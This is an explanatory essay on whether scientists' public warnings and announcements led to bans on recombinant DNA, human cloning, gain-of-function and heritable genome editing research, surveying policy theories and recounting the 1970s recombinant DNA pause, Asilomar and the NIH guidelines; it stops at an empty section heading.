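# Scientists' Publicity and Bans on Their Own Research: Four Biological Fields and Frontier AI

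## The question, the four fields and the possible outcomes

Researchers sometimes draw public attention to contested work in their own field, and governments sometimes restrict that work soon afterwards. Two American episodes ended differently. In 1974 eleven biologists, including Berg, Baltimore and Boyer, published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to put off some of their own experiments. No national statute followed in the United States. In January 1998 Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, said he would clone people. Times Higher Education reported at the time that within a week President Bill Clinton, the US Congress and the French president, Jacques Chirac, were calling for a ban.

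These two episodes do not establish that researchers who seek publicity get their work banned. The first does not fit that pattern, and the second fits it less well than the dates suggest, because European officials had drafted a ban on human cloning months before Seed spoke. Whether publicity caused the restrictions therefore has to be worked out field by field. The answer has some practical use now, because developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have also warned the public about their own work.

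### The four techniques

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. According to *Recombinant DNA Technology*, a guide from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, a biologist uses enzymes to isolate a stretch of DNA, splices it to other DNA, and puts the result into a bacterium or yeast cell, which copies it along with its own DNA. In the 1970s the bacterium was usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Berg and colleagues feared that newly built DNA, such as a gene for antibiotic resistance or a piece of a tumour virus, might spread from the laboratory into people, animals or plants. They had few data on the hazard and described the risk as potential rather than demonstrated.

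Reproductive cloning means making a child who is genetically identical to an existing person. A scientist removes the chromosomes from an egg, puts in DNA from a body cell of the person to be copied, prompts the egg to divide and places the embryo in a womb. Dolly the sheep, whose birth researchers reported in 1997, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Research cloning starts the same way but involves no pregnancy. After five to seven days, when the embryo has about 150 cells, scientists take some of them to grow stem cells. The National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) kept the two apart, and much of the later argument over cloning laws was about whether to ban one or both. Safety was the most widely shared worry. Dolly came after nearly 300 failed attempts, and a similar failure rate in humans would have meant miscarriages,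 stillbirths and severely ill children. Others objected to the copying itself. The Council of Europe, which then had 40 member nations, called deliberate human cloning "a threat to human identity" in the *Explanatory Report* on its ban.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the dispute is over its use on pathogens. Virologists may alter a virus so that it spreads more easily, infects new hosts or causes worse disease, in the hope of predicting its evolution and designing vaccines, as Mary Van Beusekom explains in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. If they succeed, the altered virus is more dangerous than the original, and it could escape by accident or be obtained by people who want to do harm. People in the field also disagree about what counts as gain-of-function research. A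 US policy of July 2026 lists seven results that can make such work "dangerous", including greater transmissibility and the reconstruction of an extinct pathogen, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026). The American Society for Microbiology replied that the policy defines its categories broadly and that shutting down such work would weaken the response to outbreaks.

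Genome editing makes specific changes to the DNA of a cell. WHO's *Human genome editing* distinguishes three uses: editing a patient's body cells, editing eggs, sperm or embryos for laboratory study only, and editing them to produce a child. Only the third, heritable genome editing, passes the changes to descendants, who have no say and would inherit any mistake. It appeals because patients treated by editing their body cells can still pass the disease mutation to their children, as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* noted in July 2026. In September, Origin Genomics, a New York company, said it might be time to reconsider the prohibition on gene-edited babies, Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*.

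### Warnings, announcements and unveilings

Publicity from inside a field comes in three kinds. In a warning, researchers say that their own work may be dangerous, as the biologists did in 1974. In an announcement of intent, someone says they will soon do something contested. Seed did this in 1998, as did the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov in June 2019, when he said he wanted to edit embryos so that deaf parents could have hearing children. In an unveiling, someone reveals that they have already done something contested, as the Chinese researcher He Jiankui did in 2018 when he announced that he had altered the DNA of twin girls, ostensibly to protect them from HIV. After Rebrikov's announcement, the head of the World Health Organization urged countries to bar further work of this kind until they had properly considered its implications, according to the Manila Bulletin's *WHO details steps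 to ensure human gene editing is safe, ethical* (2021).

We might expect the three kinds of publicity to work differently. Scientists who issue a warning can also propose a remedy, and can show restraint by stopping their own work first. An announcement of intent gives lawmakers something like a deadline. After an unveiling, lawmakers can only punish the person responsible or prevent a repeat. But real events mix the kinds. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that He Jiankui's unveiling led prominent scientists, including Eric Lander, Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, to call for a moratorium in *Nature*. Any law passed after that followed both an unveiling and a warning, so it is hard to tell which one legislators were responding to.

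Disclosure to colleagues also does not count as publicity here. Seed presented his plan at a cloning convention in December 1997, but politicians began to push for legislation only after he appeared on National Public Radio on 6 January, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Alumnus Plans to Clone Humans*. The plan was the same on both occasions but the audience was larger on the second, which is some evidence that the coverage itself had an effect.

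### The range of outcomes

Restrictions differ in who imposes them, whom they bind and when they end. The mildest outcome is no rule. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, an international treaty, invited countries to consider prohibiting most climate-related geoengineering, which includes schemes to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Josh Horton writes in SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria* that no country has taken up the invitation.

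Self-regulation means limits that a field sets and enforces itself, without a statute. The voluntary pause of 1974 is the standard example. Researchers everywhere observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

Conditions on funding go further. A public funder pays only for laboratories that follow its rules, and it can change the rules as evidence comes in. The US National Institutes of Health introduced such guidelines for recombinant DNA nearly fifty years ago. In August NIH (2026) proposed to replace them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove red tape for low-risk work. The outcome is workable regulation when research continues under conditions that officials can revise.

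A moratorium is a temporary halt that scientists can call themselves or a government can impose, as the US government did in October 2014 when it suspended funding for some gain-of-function studies. Hank Greely, a Stanford specialist in law and the biosciences, drew that distinction in 2015 in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*. The title refers to the Californian conference centre where biologists met in 1975 to decide how recombinant DNA work should resume.

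A funding ban forbids public money for an activity but leaves privately paid work legal. On 4 March 1997, Clinton issued a directive barring every federal agency from supporting human cloning, but he only asked private laboratories to hold back (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1997). ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) likewise "prohibits federal funding" for the gain-of-function work it classes as dangerous and leaves private research for a working group to consider later.

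The strictest outcome is a criminal ban, which forbids the activity whoever pays and punishes those who go ahead.

Politicians do not use these labels consistently. The bill Clinton sent to Congress in 1997 was a "ban" on human cloning for at least five years. His bioethics commission had asked for a clause requiring Congress to review the prohibition after three to five years. A prohibition that lapses unless Congress renews it is closer to a moratorium. Horton points out that a moratorium can also become a ban in practice if no one can meet the conditions for lifting it, and gives germline gene therapy as an example. Signing a treaty also falls short of a ban. The European states that signed a cloning protocol in January 1998 promised to pass laws, but the protocol still needed ratification and had no sanctions for states that failed to pass them.

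One technique can meet several of these outcomes at once. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* summarises a survey of 39 countries' rules on human genome editing. Twenty-five countries banned it by legislation, and four, including China and Japan, banned it by guidelines, which are easier to amend and harder to enforce. The rules were ambiguous in nine countries and restrictive in one. A statement that a field "was banned" therefore needs to include the place and the type of rule.

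### Whether, when and how wide

Publicity can affect a restriction in three ways. It can determine whether the restriction comes at all, bring forward or delay one that was coming anyway, or change which activities the restriction covers, whom it binds and what penalties it carries. A ban that follows an announcement does not necessarily show any of these effects, because it may already have been in preparation.

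| Possible effect | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a restriction comes | No one had drafted a rule before the event; legislators who had opposed one changed their votes and gave the event as their reason | A draft with the same content predates the event |
| When it comes | A stalled bill gains a sponsor, a hearing or a vote within weeks | The vote or signing keeps to a date that officials had already set |
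| How wide it is | The final text covers work that earlier drafts left alone | The scope of the final text matches the earlier drafts |

The European cloning protocol is a good test of the method. Nineteen countries signed it less than a week after Seed's announcement, but the Associated Press' *European countries sign ban on human cloning* noted that officials had planned the signing months before. The Council of Europe's *Draft Additional Protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) dates from early July. The Council's parliamentary assembly debated it in September, and *Human cloning, vaguely defined* (BioCentury, 1997) reported its adoption on 10 November. Seed's announcement therefore cannot explain why the ban came, and it had little effect on the timing. Other publicity may still have contributed, because the Council tied its decision to the cloned sheep, according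 to The Irish Times' *Protocol on human cloning*, and Dolly's birth had been unveiled to the public.

In the United States, Seed's influence is less clear. In his radio address of 10 January 1998, Clinton said he had learned that week of a scientist's plan to clone a human being. The Public Papers of the Presidents (1998) confirms that he meant Seed. But Clinton had proposed a ban before then. In the same address, he asked Congress to pass the bill he had sent it the previous June (White House, *Radio Address by the President to the Nation*, 1998). The journalist Lisa Seachrist reported that month that the bill still had no sponsor in either chamber. Seed may have prompted Clinton to press for the ban when he did, but this would have been a weak effect, since Congress never passed the bill. Also that month, the Food and Drug Administration announced that no one could attempt human cloning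 without its approval, as Denise Casey of the Human Genome Project's information service recorded. That announcement is more likely to have been a response to Seed, though the shared month is only weak evidence of a connection.

The prospect of a ban can also cause publicity. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Announces Plans for the First Human Clone* reports that Seed said he meant to clone a person before Congress could forbid it. If so, the prospect of a ban helped prompt his announcement.

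### What the evidence can and cannot show

Dated documents such as drafts, votes and directives are the best evidence on these questions because they establish the order of events, which can rule out some causes. They do not show what would have happened without the publicity. Speeches show which events politicians thought worth citing, but politicians cite whatever helps a proposal they already favour. News reports date the reactions to the day, but journalists writing during an uproar tend to overrate its importance. For example, Times Higher Education wrote that Seed had "at a stroke" made legislation a necessity, but some years later the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, complained that policymakers had failed to address cloning in any significant way.

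Counts of news stories measure attention and opinion surveys measure what people tell interviewers, but neither shows that a legislator acted on that attention or those opinions. Theories of how attention turns into law can help identify what to look for in a case, but a mechanism that is plausible in general may have been absent from that case. Comparing fields can show which conditions tend to accompany bans, but the four main cases differ in far more ways than four cases can test.

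Selection bias also limits what these fields can show. Recombinant DNA, cloning, gain-of-function virology and heritable editing are the usual examples because they are famous, and they are famous partly because the public reacted and governments responded. Historians find little trace of warnings that everyone ignored, so publicity looks more powerful than it is. They also find little trace of restrictions that officials adopted quietly, so they can miss bans that needed no publicity. If three of four famous fields met with bans, we could infer almost nothing from that about how often publicity leads to a ban. Greely thought in 2015 that a couple of examples were too few to support any conclusion about whether scientists' own moratoria work.

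The cases are also not independent. Scientists who called for a pause on germline editing in 2015 knew what had happened at Asilomar in 1975, and researchers on climate intervention held their own meeting there in 2010. When a later field repeats the pattern of an earlier one, its members may simply have copied it.

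## Theories of how public attention turns into law

Four well-known theories of public attention differ in their predictions of how soon a restriction will follow publicity, how much work it will cover and how long it will last. An economic theory adds an account of what a field can do to prevent a statute. None of the theorists was writing mainly about scientists who publicise their own work, so applying the theories to laboratories takes some inference.

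### Rising and fading attention

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public concern about a domestic problem rises and falls in a cycle of its own, which depends less on whether the problem is getting worse than on how the public and the media behave. He called this the issue-attention cycle and gave it five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage the bad condition exists and some experts may be alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed.
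2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm come next, often after dramatic events. People are frightened and also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People then realise the cost. A solution would take a great deal of money and would require sacrifices from large groups, some of whom benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Public interest gradually declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and usually another issue is entering its second stage.
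5. In the post-problem stage attention returns only now and then, but the agencies and programmes that date from the alarm remain.

The cycle implies that a restriction has to come during the alarm or soon after it, before the pressure fades. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested this against changes in the organisation of the US federal government. Reorganisation peaked when public concern was highest or immediately afterwards. This supports Downs, although setting up an office is usually easier than passing a ban.

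The cycle's implications for the breadth of laws are less definite. The confidence of the second stage should favour sweeping laws, and the third stage should narrow them as people realise what they would have to give up. How much they narrow would depend on who has to make the sacrifices. Downs gave the example of smog, which comes partly from cars that millions of people want to keep driving. A ban on reproductive cloning would require almost nobody to give anything up, so a legislature could pass one without second thoughts, whereas a ban on recombinant DNA would have stopped work that many laboratories wanted to do.

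Downs was more explicit about durability. He wrote that new institutions "almost always persist" and often have some effect after attention has moved elsewhere. A rule that passes during the alarm should therefore outlast it. However, he thought only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and not be intrinsically exciting. Human cloning does not fit the last condition well, so it may hold attention for longer than the cycle suggests.

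### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon thought that public attention alone was not enough to change policy. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews from the late 1970s, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book. Kingdon described three "streams" that usually run separately: the problems people notice, the proposals specialists develop, and politics, meaning elections, lobbying and the public mood. Policy can change when the three meet in a brief "policy window". Small events can matter. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) gives the example of a new judge's appointment, which could set the politics stream moving.

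DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that Kingdon's theory is meant for situations in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. For example, someone who sees cloning as a safety problem may want a moratorium until the technique improves, while someone who sees it as a threat to human identity will want a ban with no end date.

The order of events also matters. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that specialists may need to have a solution ready before policymakers take an interest, because attention often shifts suddenly to another problem before anyone can consider the options from scratch. Most policy windows close unused. Kingdon's theory therefore implies that a law will pass quickly if a draft is ready, that it probably won't pass otherwise, and that it will be about as broad as the draft. The European cloning protocol fits, since its draft was ready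 months before Seed spoke. The theory offers little on how long a law will last, because Kingdon studied how issues reach the agenda and not how final decisions are made. He did think that success in one field could spill over into neighbouring ones, which would make a second ban easier to pass than the first.

A focusing event is a sudden, widely reported event that moves a problem up the political agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared four types: earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill did highly visible damage, and public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill clean-up legislation. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. Birkland argued that its effects were intangible and that the politics of nuclear power were already highly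 polarised.

We should therefore expect quick legislation where the damage is visible and a bill has already stalled, and slower or vaguer results where opposing camps have formed. We should also expect the law to deal mainly with the kind of harm people saw. It may last, because the divisions that delayed it for years would also make it hard to repeal.

Scientists' publicity does not fit this theory well. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia entry, describes focusing events as sudden, rare and harmful. Warnings about possible hazards and announcements of intent do no such harm. An unveiling comes closer to a focusing event, though the harm may take years to appear. If legislators act in response to harm, unveilings should lead to laws more often than warnings do.

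### How alarm spreads

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues try to explain why risks that experts consider minor sometimes cause a public outcry. In their account, news of a risk passes through "stations", which include scientists, public agencies, the media, activist groups and circles of friends. Each station strengthens or weakens the signal. People then interpret what they have heard and act on it, and their actions have further effects.

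A message from an independent scientist or a group of Nobel laureates may get attention and belief that a press release from the nuclear industry would not. More coverage, open disagreement among experts, dramatic presentation and the images a term calls up all increase alarm. Alarm may be hard to reverse, and Kasperson and colleagues cite Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

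An event can also matter for what it implies about the future, which is called its signal value. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a recombinant DNA laboratory may cause great concern if people conclude that nobody understands or controls the risk. In *Incorporating structural models into research on the social amplification of risk*, Burns, Slovic and colleagues (1993) found support for part of this. Public response appeared to depend on whether people blamed incompetent management and whether they took the event as a sign of future risk.

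The effects can reach people who had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland ordered the burning of 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers at first celebrated, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25%. The accident at Three Mile Island was unlikely to kill anyone, yet it led to stricter regulation and reduced operation of reactors around the world. Kasperson and colleagues thought the accident might even have increased concern about genetic engineering.

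Amplification therefore implies broad restrictions that cover related techniques and careful laboratories as well as the technique or laboratory that caused the alarm. A law against reproductive cloning that also banned research cloning would be an example. This theory is less specific about timing than the others, because the effects spread in rounds. Restrictions might last if a technique acquired a stigma, but in 1988 nobody knew how long such stigma lasted. The process can also reduce public concern. Indoor radon and smoking were well-documented causes of death that aroused relatively little public interest, so a sound warning from experts may achieve nothing.

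### Self-regulation under threat of a statute

In these theories the field has little control over what happens to it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, gave it more. They studied firms that pollute and consumers who could campaign for a law. Campaigning takes effort, so consumers will do it only if the law would improve matters enough to justify that effort. Firms can therefore prevent a campaign by voluntarily cleaning up until a law would add too little, even if they clean up less than the law would have required. Maxwell and colleagues found that firms reduced their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation increased, which they measured by growth in the membership of conservation groups.

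A simple version for a scientific field needs four quantities. Let C be the cost of restraint, H the harm that a statute would do to the field, p₀ the chance of a statute if the field carries on as before, and p₁ the chance if it restrains itself. Carrying on has an expected cost of p₀ × H. Restraint costs C for certain and leaves an expected cost of p₁ × H. The field does better to restrain itself when

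C < (p₀ − p₁) × H

In words, restraint has to cost less than the fall in the chance of a statute times the harm the statute would do.

Suppose a statute would cost 20 laboratories $100 million in total, and a pause would cost them $10 million. After a public alarm, the chance of a statute is 40% without a pause and 15% with one. By cutting the chance by 25 percentage points, the pause saves the laboratories an expected $25 million, which is more than it costs them. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

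| Situation | Chance of a statute | Cost of restraint ($m) | Expected harm from a statute ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm, no pause | 5% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Alarm, no pause | 40% | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Alarm, all 20 pause | 15% | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Alarm, 19 pause and one defects | 60% | 9.5 | 60 | 69.5 |

The inequality can explain why scientists hold back once the public is alarmed, but not why they would raise the alarm themselves. If they cared only about avoiding statutes, they would keep quiet, and their field would face an expected cost of $5 million. Scientists who issue a warning anyway must be worried about the hazard or expect someone else to reveal it on worse terms.

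### The defector

Each laboratory decides for itself whether to pause, although the calculation so far treats the field as making a single decision. If the 20 laboratories share the costs equally, each pays $0.5 million for the pause and would lose $5 million from a statute. Suppose that one laboratory breaks the pause, gains fame worth $3 million to it in investment and prestige, and raises the chance of a statute from 15% to 60%. One breach could plausibly raise the chance that much if, as Burns and colleagues found, people react to signs of bad management and of more trouble to come.

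The defector gains $3 million from fame and saves $0.5 million by not pausing. Its share of the extra expected harm is 45% of $5 million, or $2.25 million, so it comes out $1.25 million ahead. The other 19 laboratories together lose nearly $43 million. If the chance of a statute now stays at 60% whatever they do, they have no reason to keep paying for the pause. He Jiankui, who edited embryos after other scientists had called for a pause, is an obvious candidate for the role of defector.

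Large fields are more vulnerable because more laboratories share the harm, so less of it falls on the one that causes it. With the same totals, a laboratory would benefit from breaking the pause in a field of 12 laboratories but not in a field of 11. A large field also has more people who might break the pause for reasons of their own. If each laboratory independently has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 18% among 10 laboratories and 98% among 200. Easy entry adds to the risk, because a newcomer with no other work in the field loses nothing if a statute shuts the field down.

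Voluntary restraint should therefore hold best where there are few laboratories, or where funders, journals or suppliers can punish a breach. Elsewhere, careful laboratories may come to want a law, because a statute that imposed only the conditions they already met would do them little harm and would also bind laboratories that ignored those conditions. A field in this position might ask for workable regulation to protect itself from a ban.

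### Rival predictions

The theories conflict at several points that the case histories can test:

- On Kingdon's theory, a law that follows publicity within months should match a draft that already existed. If amplification matters more, the law should go beyond the draft and cover neighbouring work.
- Birkland's findings suggest that visible harm leads to laws more readily than warnings do. On the amplification account, a warning from eminent scientists may be enough if the technique is unfamiliar.
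- Downs's cycle implies that a bill which misses the peak of attention will probably fail. A lasting stigma could keep the pressure up for years after the coverage has fallen.
- In the self-regulation model a pause lowers the chance of a statute. Amplification could have the opposite effect, if the public takes the pause as proof that the danger is serious.

Critics mainly object that these theories explain past cases more easily than they predict new ones. Clinton's cloning bill stalled despite the uproar over Seed. A follower of Kingdon can say that the window closed unused, but if the bill had passed, the same person could have said that the streams had met. Downs allowed his stages to vary in length, so a late law may only mean a long second stage. Kasperson and colleagues admitted that they did not yet have a full theory, and left open whether such a theory could ever predict particular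 public responses. The self-regulation model depends on probabilities that nobody can observe, and choosing them afterwards can make almost any decision look sensible.

Dated records make it harder to explain away outcomes that contradict a theory. A detailed law with no earlier draft would count against Kingdon's theory, and a first ban that came long after attention had faded would count against Downs's.

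## Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1983: a pause that ended in guidelines

On 28 June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Paul Berg at Stanford University to object to an experiment. Berg's laboratory planned to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*. Pollack warned that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread cancer if they escaped.

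Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted other scientists, and by the autumn he had postponed the step that worried Pollack. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981, so he knew the documents well and also had a stake in how the story was told. Mertz gave up the experiment for good. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) uses a 1977 interview with her to show that her doubts went beyond safety and that she was uneasy about developing genetic engineering at all.

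For two years the argument stayed among biologists. Berg helped arrange a first Asilomar meeting, on the hazards of tumour viruses, in January 1973. The organisers did not invite the press, and the published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA.

### Two public letters

The technique then became much easier. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small summer meeting, that an enzyme called EcoRI could cut DNA from different sources so that the ends stuck together. He and Stanley Cohen had used it to join two plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA) that each carried a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to hold a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, the participants who had not yet left voted to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem.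 They also agreed to publish the letter, which *Science* printed that September.

The Academy put Berg in charge. He met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974, and by Berg's recollection one of them, Norton Zinder, said that "if we had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments. On 18 July they released their letter at a press conference. The experiments they wanted scientists to put off fell into two classes:

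- making plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to form toxins, that those bacteria did not already have;
- linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

They asked scientists only to think carefully before joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

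Cohen, who worked on plasmids, signed the letter out of concern for his field rather than worry about the hazard. He feared that a committee of cancer researchers would restrict plasmid work and spare their own. After he threatened to write a rival letter, Berg invited him to endorse the committee's. The public had heard about the benefits of the research before the hazards. Yi recounts that David Baltimore, a member of Berg's group, told a *New York Times* reporter about an experiment that put frog genes into bacteria. The resulting article, in May 1974, described "bacterial factories" that might one day make insulin. A licensing manager at Stanford read it, and in November, during the pause, the university applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique.

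Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that even scientists who disagreed with the pause kept to it, although no one had the power to punish a breach. Grace was writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wanted to know whether people preparing for risks from AI could learn from the episode. In France, the government's research agency gave the pause some official backing by applying the same limits when it reviewed grants.

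### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 molecular biologists met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, which later gave its name to a set of AI principles. About 90 were American, and the rest came from twelve other countries. Berg took suggestions but made the final choice of participants himself. He and the other organisers also invited a few lawyers and sixteen journalists, who agreed to file no stories until the meeting was over.

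Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of human beings and of military uses. The planners had briefly considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist. When one of them asked him about hazards, Signer proposed to talk about eugenics and who should control the direction of research, and they did not invite him. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. Participants received copies, but the conference never formally discussed it.

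Most of the argument was about how dangerous the bacteria could be. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They admitted they had little experience with them. James Watson, who had signed the letter seven months earlier, called for an end to the pause without the detailed restrictions this group wanted. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, thought his own working group was too relaxed and wrote a minority report by himself. He wanted researchers to wait for safer carrier organisms before they recombined DNA from animal viruses.

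Lawyers spoke on the last evening. Roger Dworkin explained how courts might hold scientists liable for any harm, and suggested that even the Secretary of Labor might gain authority over the rules. Fredrickson thought this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers stayed up drafting a statement, and the next morning the conference agreed by an overwhelming show of hands that work should resume with safeguards.

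Berg called the final vote, on the whole statement, as the lunch bell was ringing. Observers counted four or five hands against, which Fredrickson identifies as those of Watson, Cohen, Joshua Lederberg, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky. Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen. The count probably overstates the agreement, since Anderson later said he had voted in favour only because he had not had time to consider all the issues. Grace also repeats a complaint from Cohen and Boyer that the atmosphere made people afraid to vote as they believed.

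### The NIH guidelines

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. Full guidelines followed in June 1976 and matched each kind of experiment to a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4. A P3 laboratory needed controlled access and air pressure low enough to keep air from flowing out. A P4 laboratory also needed airlocks, showers and treatment of its waste. Researchers also had to use weakened strains of *E. coli* that were less likely to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines prohibited a few experiments.

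The rules bound only researchers with NIH funding. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982), reports that other federal agencies soon adopted the rules for their own grantees and that most companies chose to comply. Its chronology shows that NIH quickly loosened the rules once it had a procedure for doing so.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | New version with a standing procedure for revision; six non-biologists join the advisory committee a week later |
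| January 1980 | Lower containment for some work with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain in about 80% of studies |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for further host organisms and less paperwork |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 |
| April 1982 | Further revision; rules stay mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

Some of the people who had asked for caution now wanted to relax the guidelines further. In April 1981 Baltimore and Allan Campbell, another Asilomar participant, proposed making them a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee kept them mandatory. By about 1982 the committee had largely finished the work that the Asilomar organisers had foreseen for it, and over the next two years its members debated whether to start reviewing experiments that put genes into patients.

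The guidelines were workable, but for the first two years they were not very flexible because the 1976 version had no clear procedure for revision. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the committee, wrote in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that proposals to change the rules could therefore look like attempts to break them.

### The Cambridge moratorium

City councillors in Cambridge, Massachusetts, were the first American politicians to stop any of the research. Harvard University wanted to build a special laboratory for recombinant DNA there, and in June 1976 the *Boston Phoenix*, a local weekly, ran an exposé about it. The council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July before overflowing audiences. Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted the work stopped. Time's *Doomsday* quoted him as warning that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein."

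At the second hearing the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, and Harvard and MIT agreed to it. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reported that the moratorium covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, and complained that less restricted work continued. Two years later, Chira's *Harvard Crimson* article *Red Tape and DNA* described a halt to all recombinant DNA research. The 1976 account is more likely to be right, since its writers had followed the hearings and wanted a wider ban than they got.

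The council also appointed a review board of citizens, none of them research scientists, and extended the moratorium by four months while the board worked. The board recommended that the research continue under the NIH guidelines with some additions. At the February 1977 vote, the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban. It then passed the board's recommendations unanimously, as Dalton reported the next day in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The ordinance allowed experiments up to the P3 level and set up a five-member committee to oversee them. Barbara Ackerman, the councillor who steered it through, said the city could not stop the research anyway, because scientists would "do it in their basements in Belmont," a neighbouring town.

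Maryland and New York followed with state laws, and five more towns, including Berkeley and Princeton, adopted local rules (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017, *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*).

### The bills in Congress

Senator Edward Kennedy held a hearing on genetic engineering in April 1975, two months after Asilomar. He complained that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy and "making it in private". His first bill would only have set up a commission to study new biomedical science. The Senate passed it in May 1976, but it died in the House.

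Bills to regulate the research came after the NIH guidelines and the Cambridge vote, more than two years after the Berg letter. Spivak and colleagues count 14 bills from mid-1976 to the end of 1978, and other accounts give totals from 12 to 16. Some would have set up licensing and inspection, and at least one would have stopped all the research until someone had assessed the risk. Paul Rogers of Florida called Fredrickson as his first witness at a House hearing on 17 March 1977 (House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment, *Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232*, 1977). Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that Congress would pass a law and treated its scope and strictness as the open questions.

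Kennedy's new bill, S. 1217, alarmed scientists the most. Under it, an eleven-member national commission, including six non-biologists, would have set safety standards and licensed laboratories. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* noted that the bill also provided for teams of inspectors and fines of up to $10,000 a day.

Many researchers had asked for a federal law that spring because they preferred one national standard to different rules in every university town, but they turned against Kennedy's version when they read it. Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist at Brandeis University, helped assemble a coalition of more than two dozen scientific societies. The coalition wanted authority to stay with the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, who could change the rules as evidence came in, and wanted researchers well represented on local safety committees. Halvorson told Fields, in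 *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, that four years of experiments had shown that foreign DNA either left bacteria's ability to cause disease unchanged or reduced it.

Universities lobbied separately over pre-emption, the overriding of stricter local rules by federal law. Harvard had just been through the Cambridge moratorium and wanted strong pre-emption. With two other universities it formed Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 institutions. Harvard also drafted a bill for the House committee. The next House bill was so close to Harvard's draft that a congressional aide called it "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form", according to *Playing to Win*, a *Harvard Crimson* article from March 1978.

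### Why no federal statute passed

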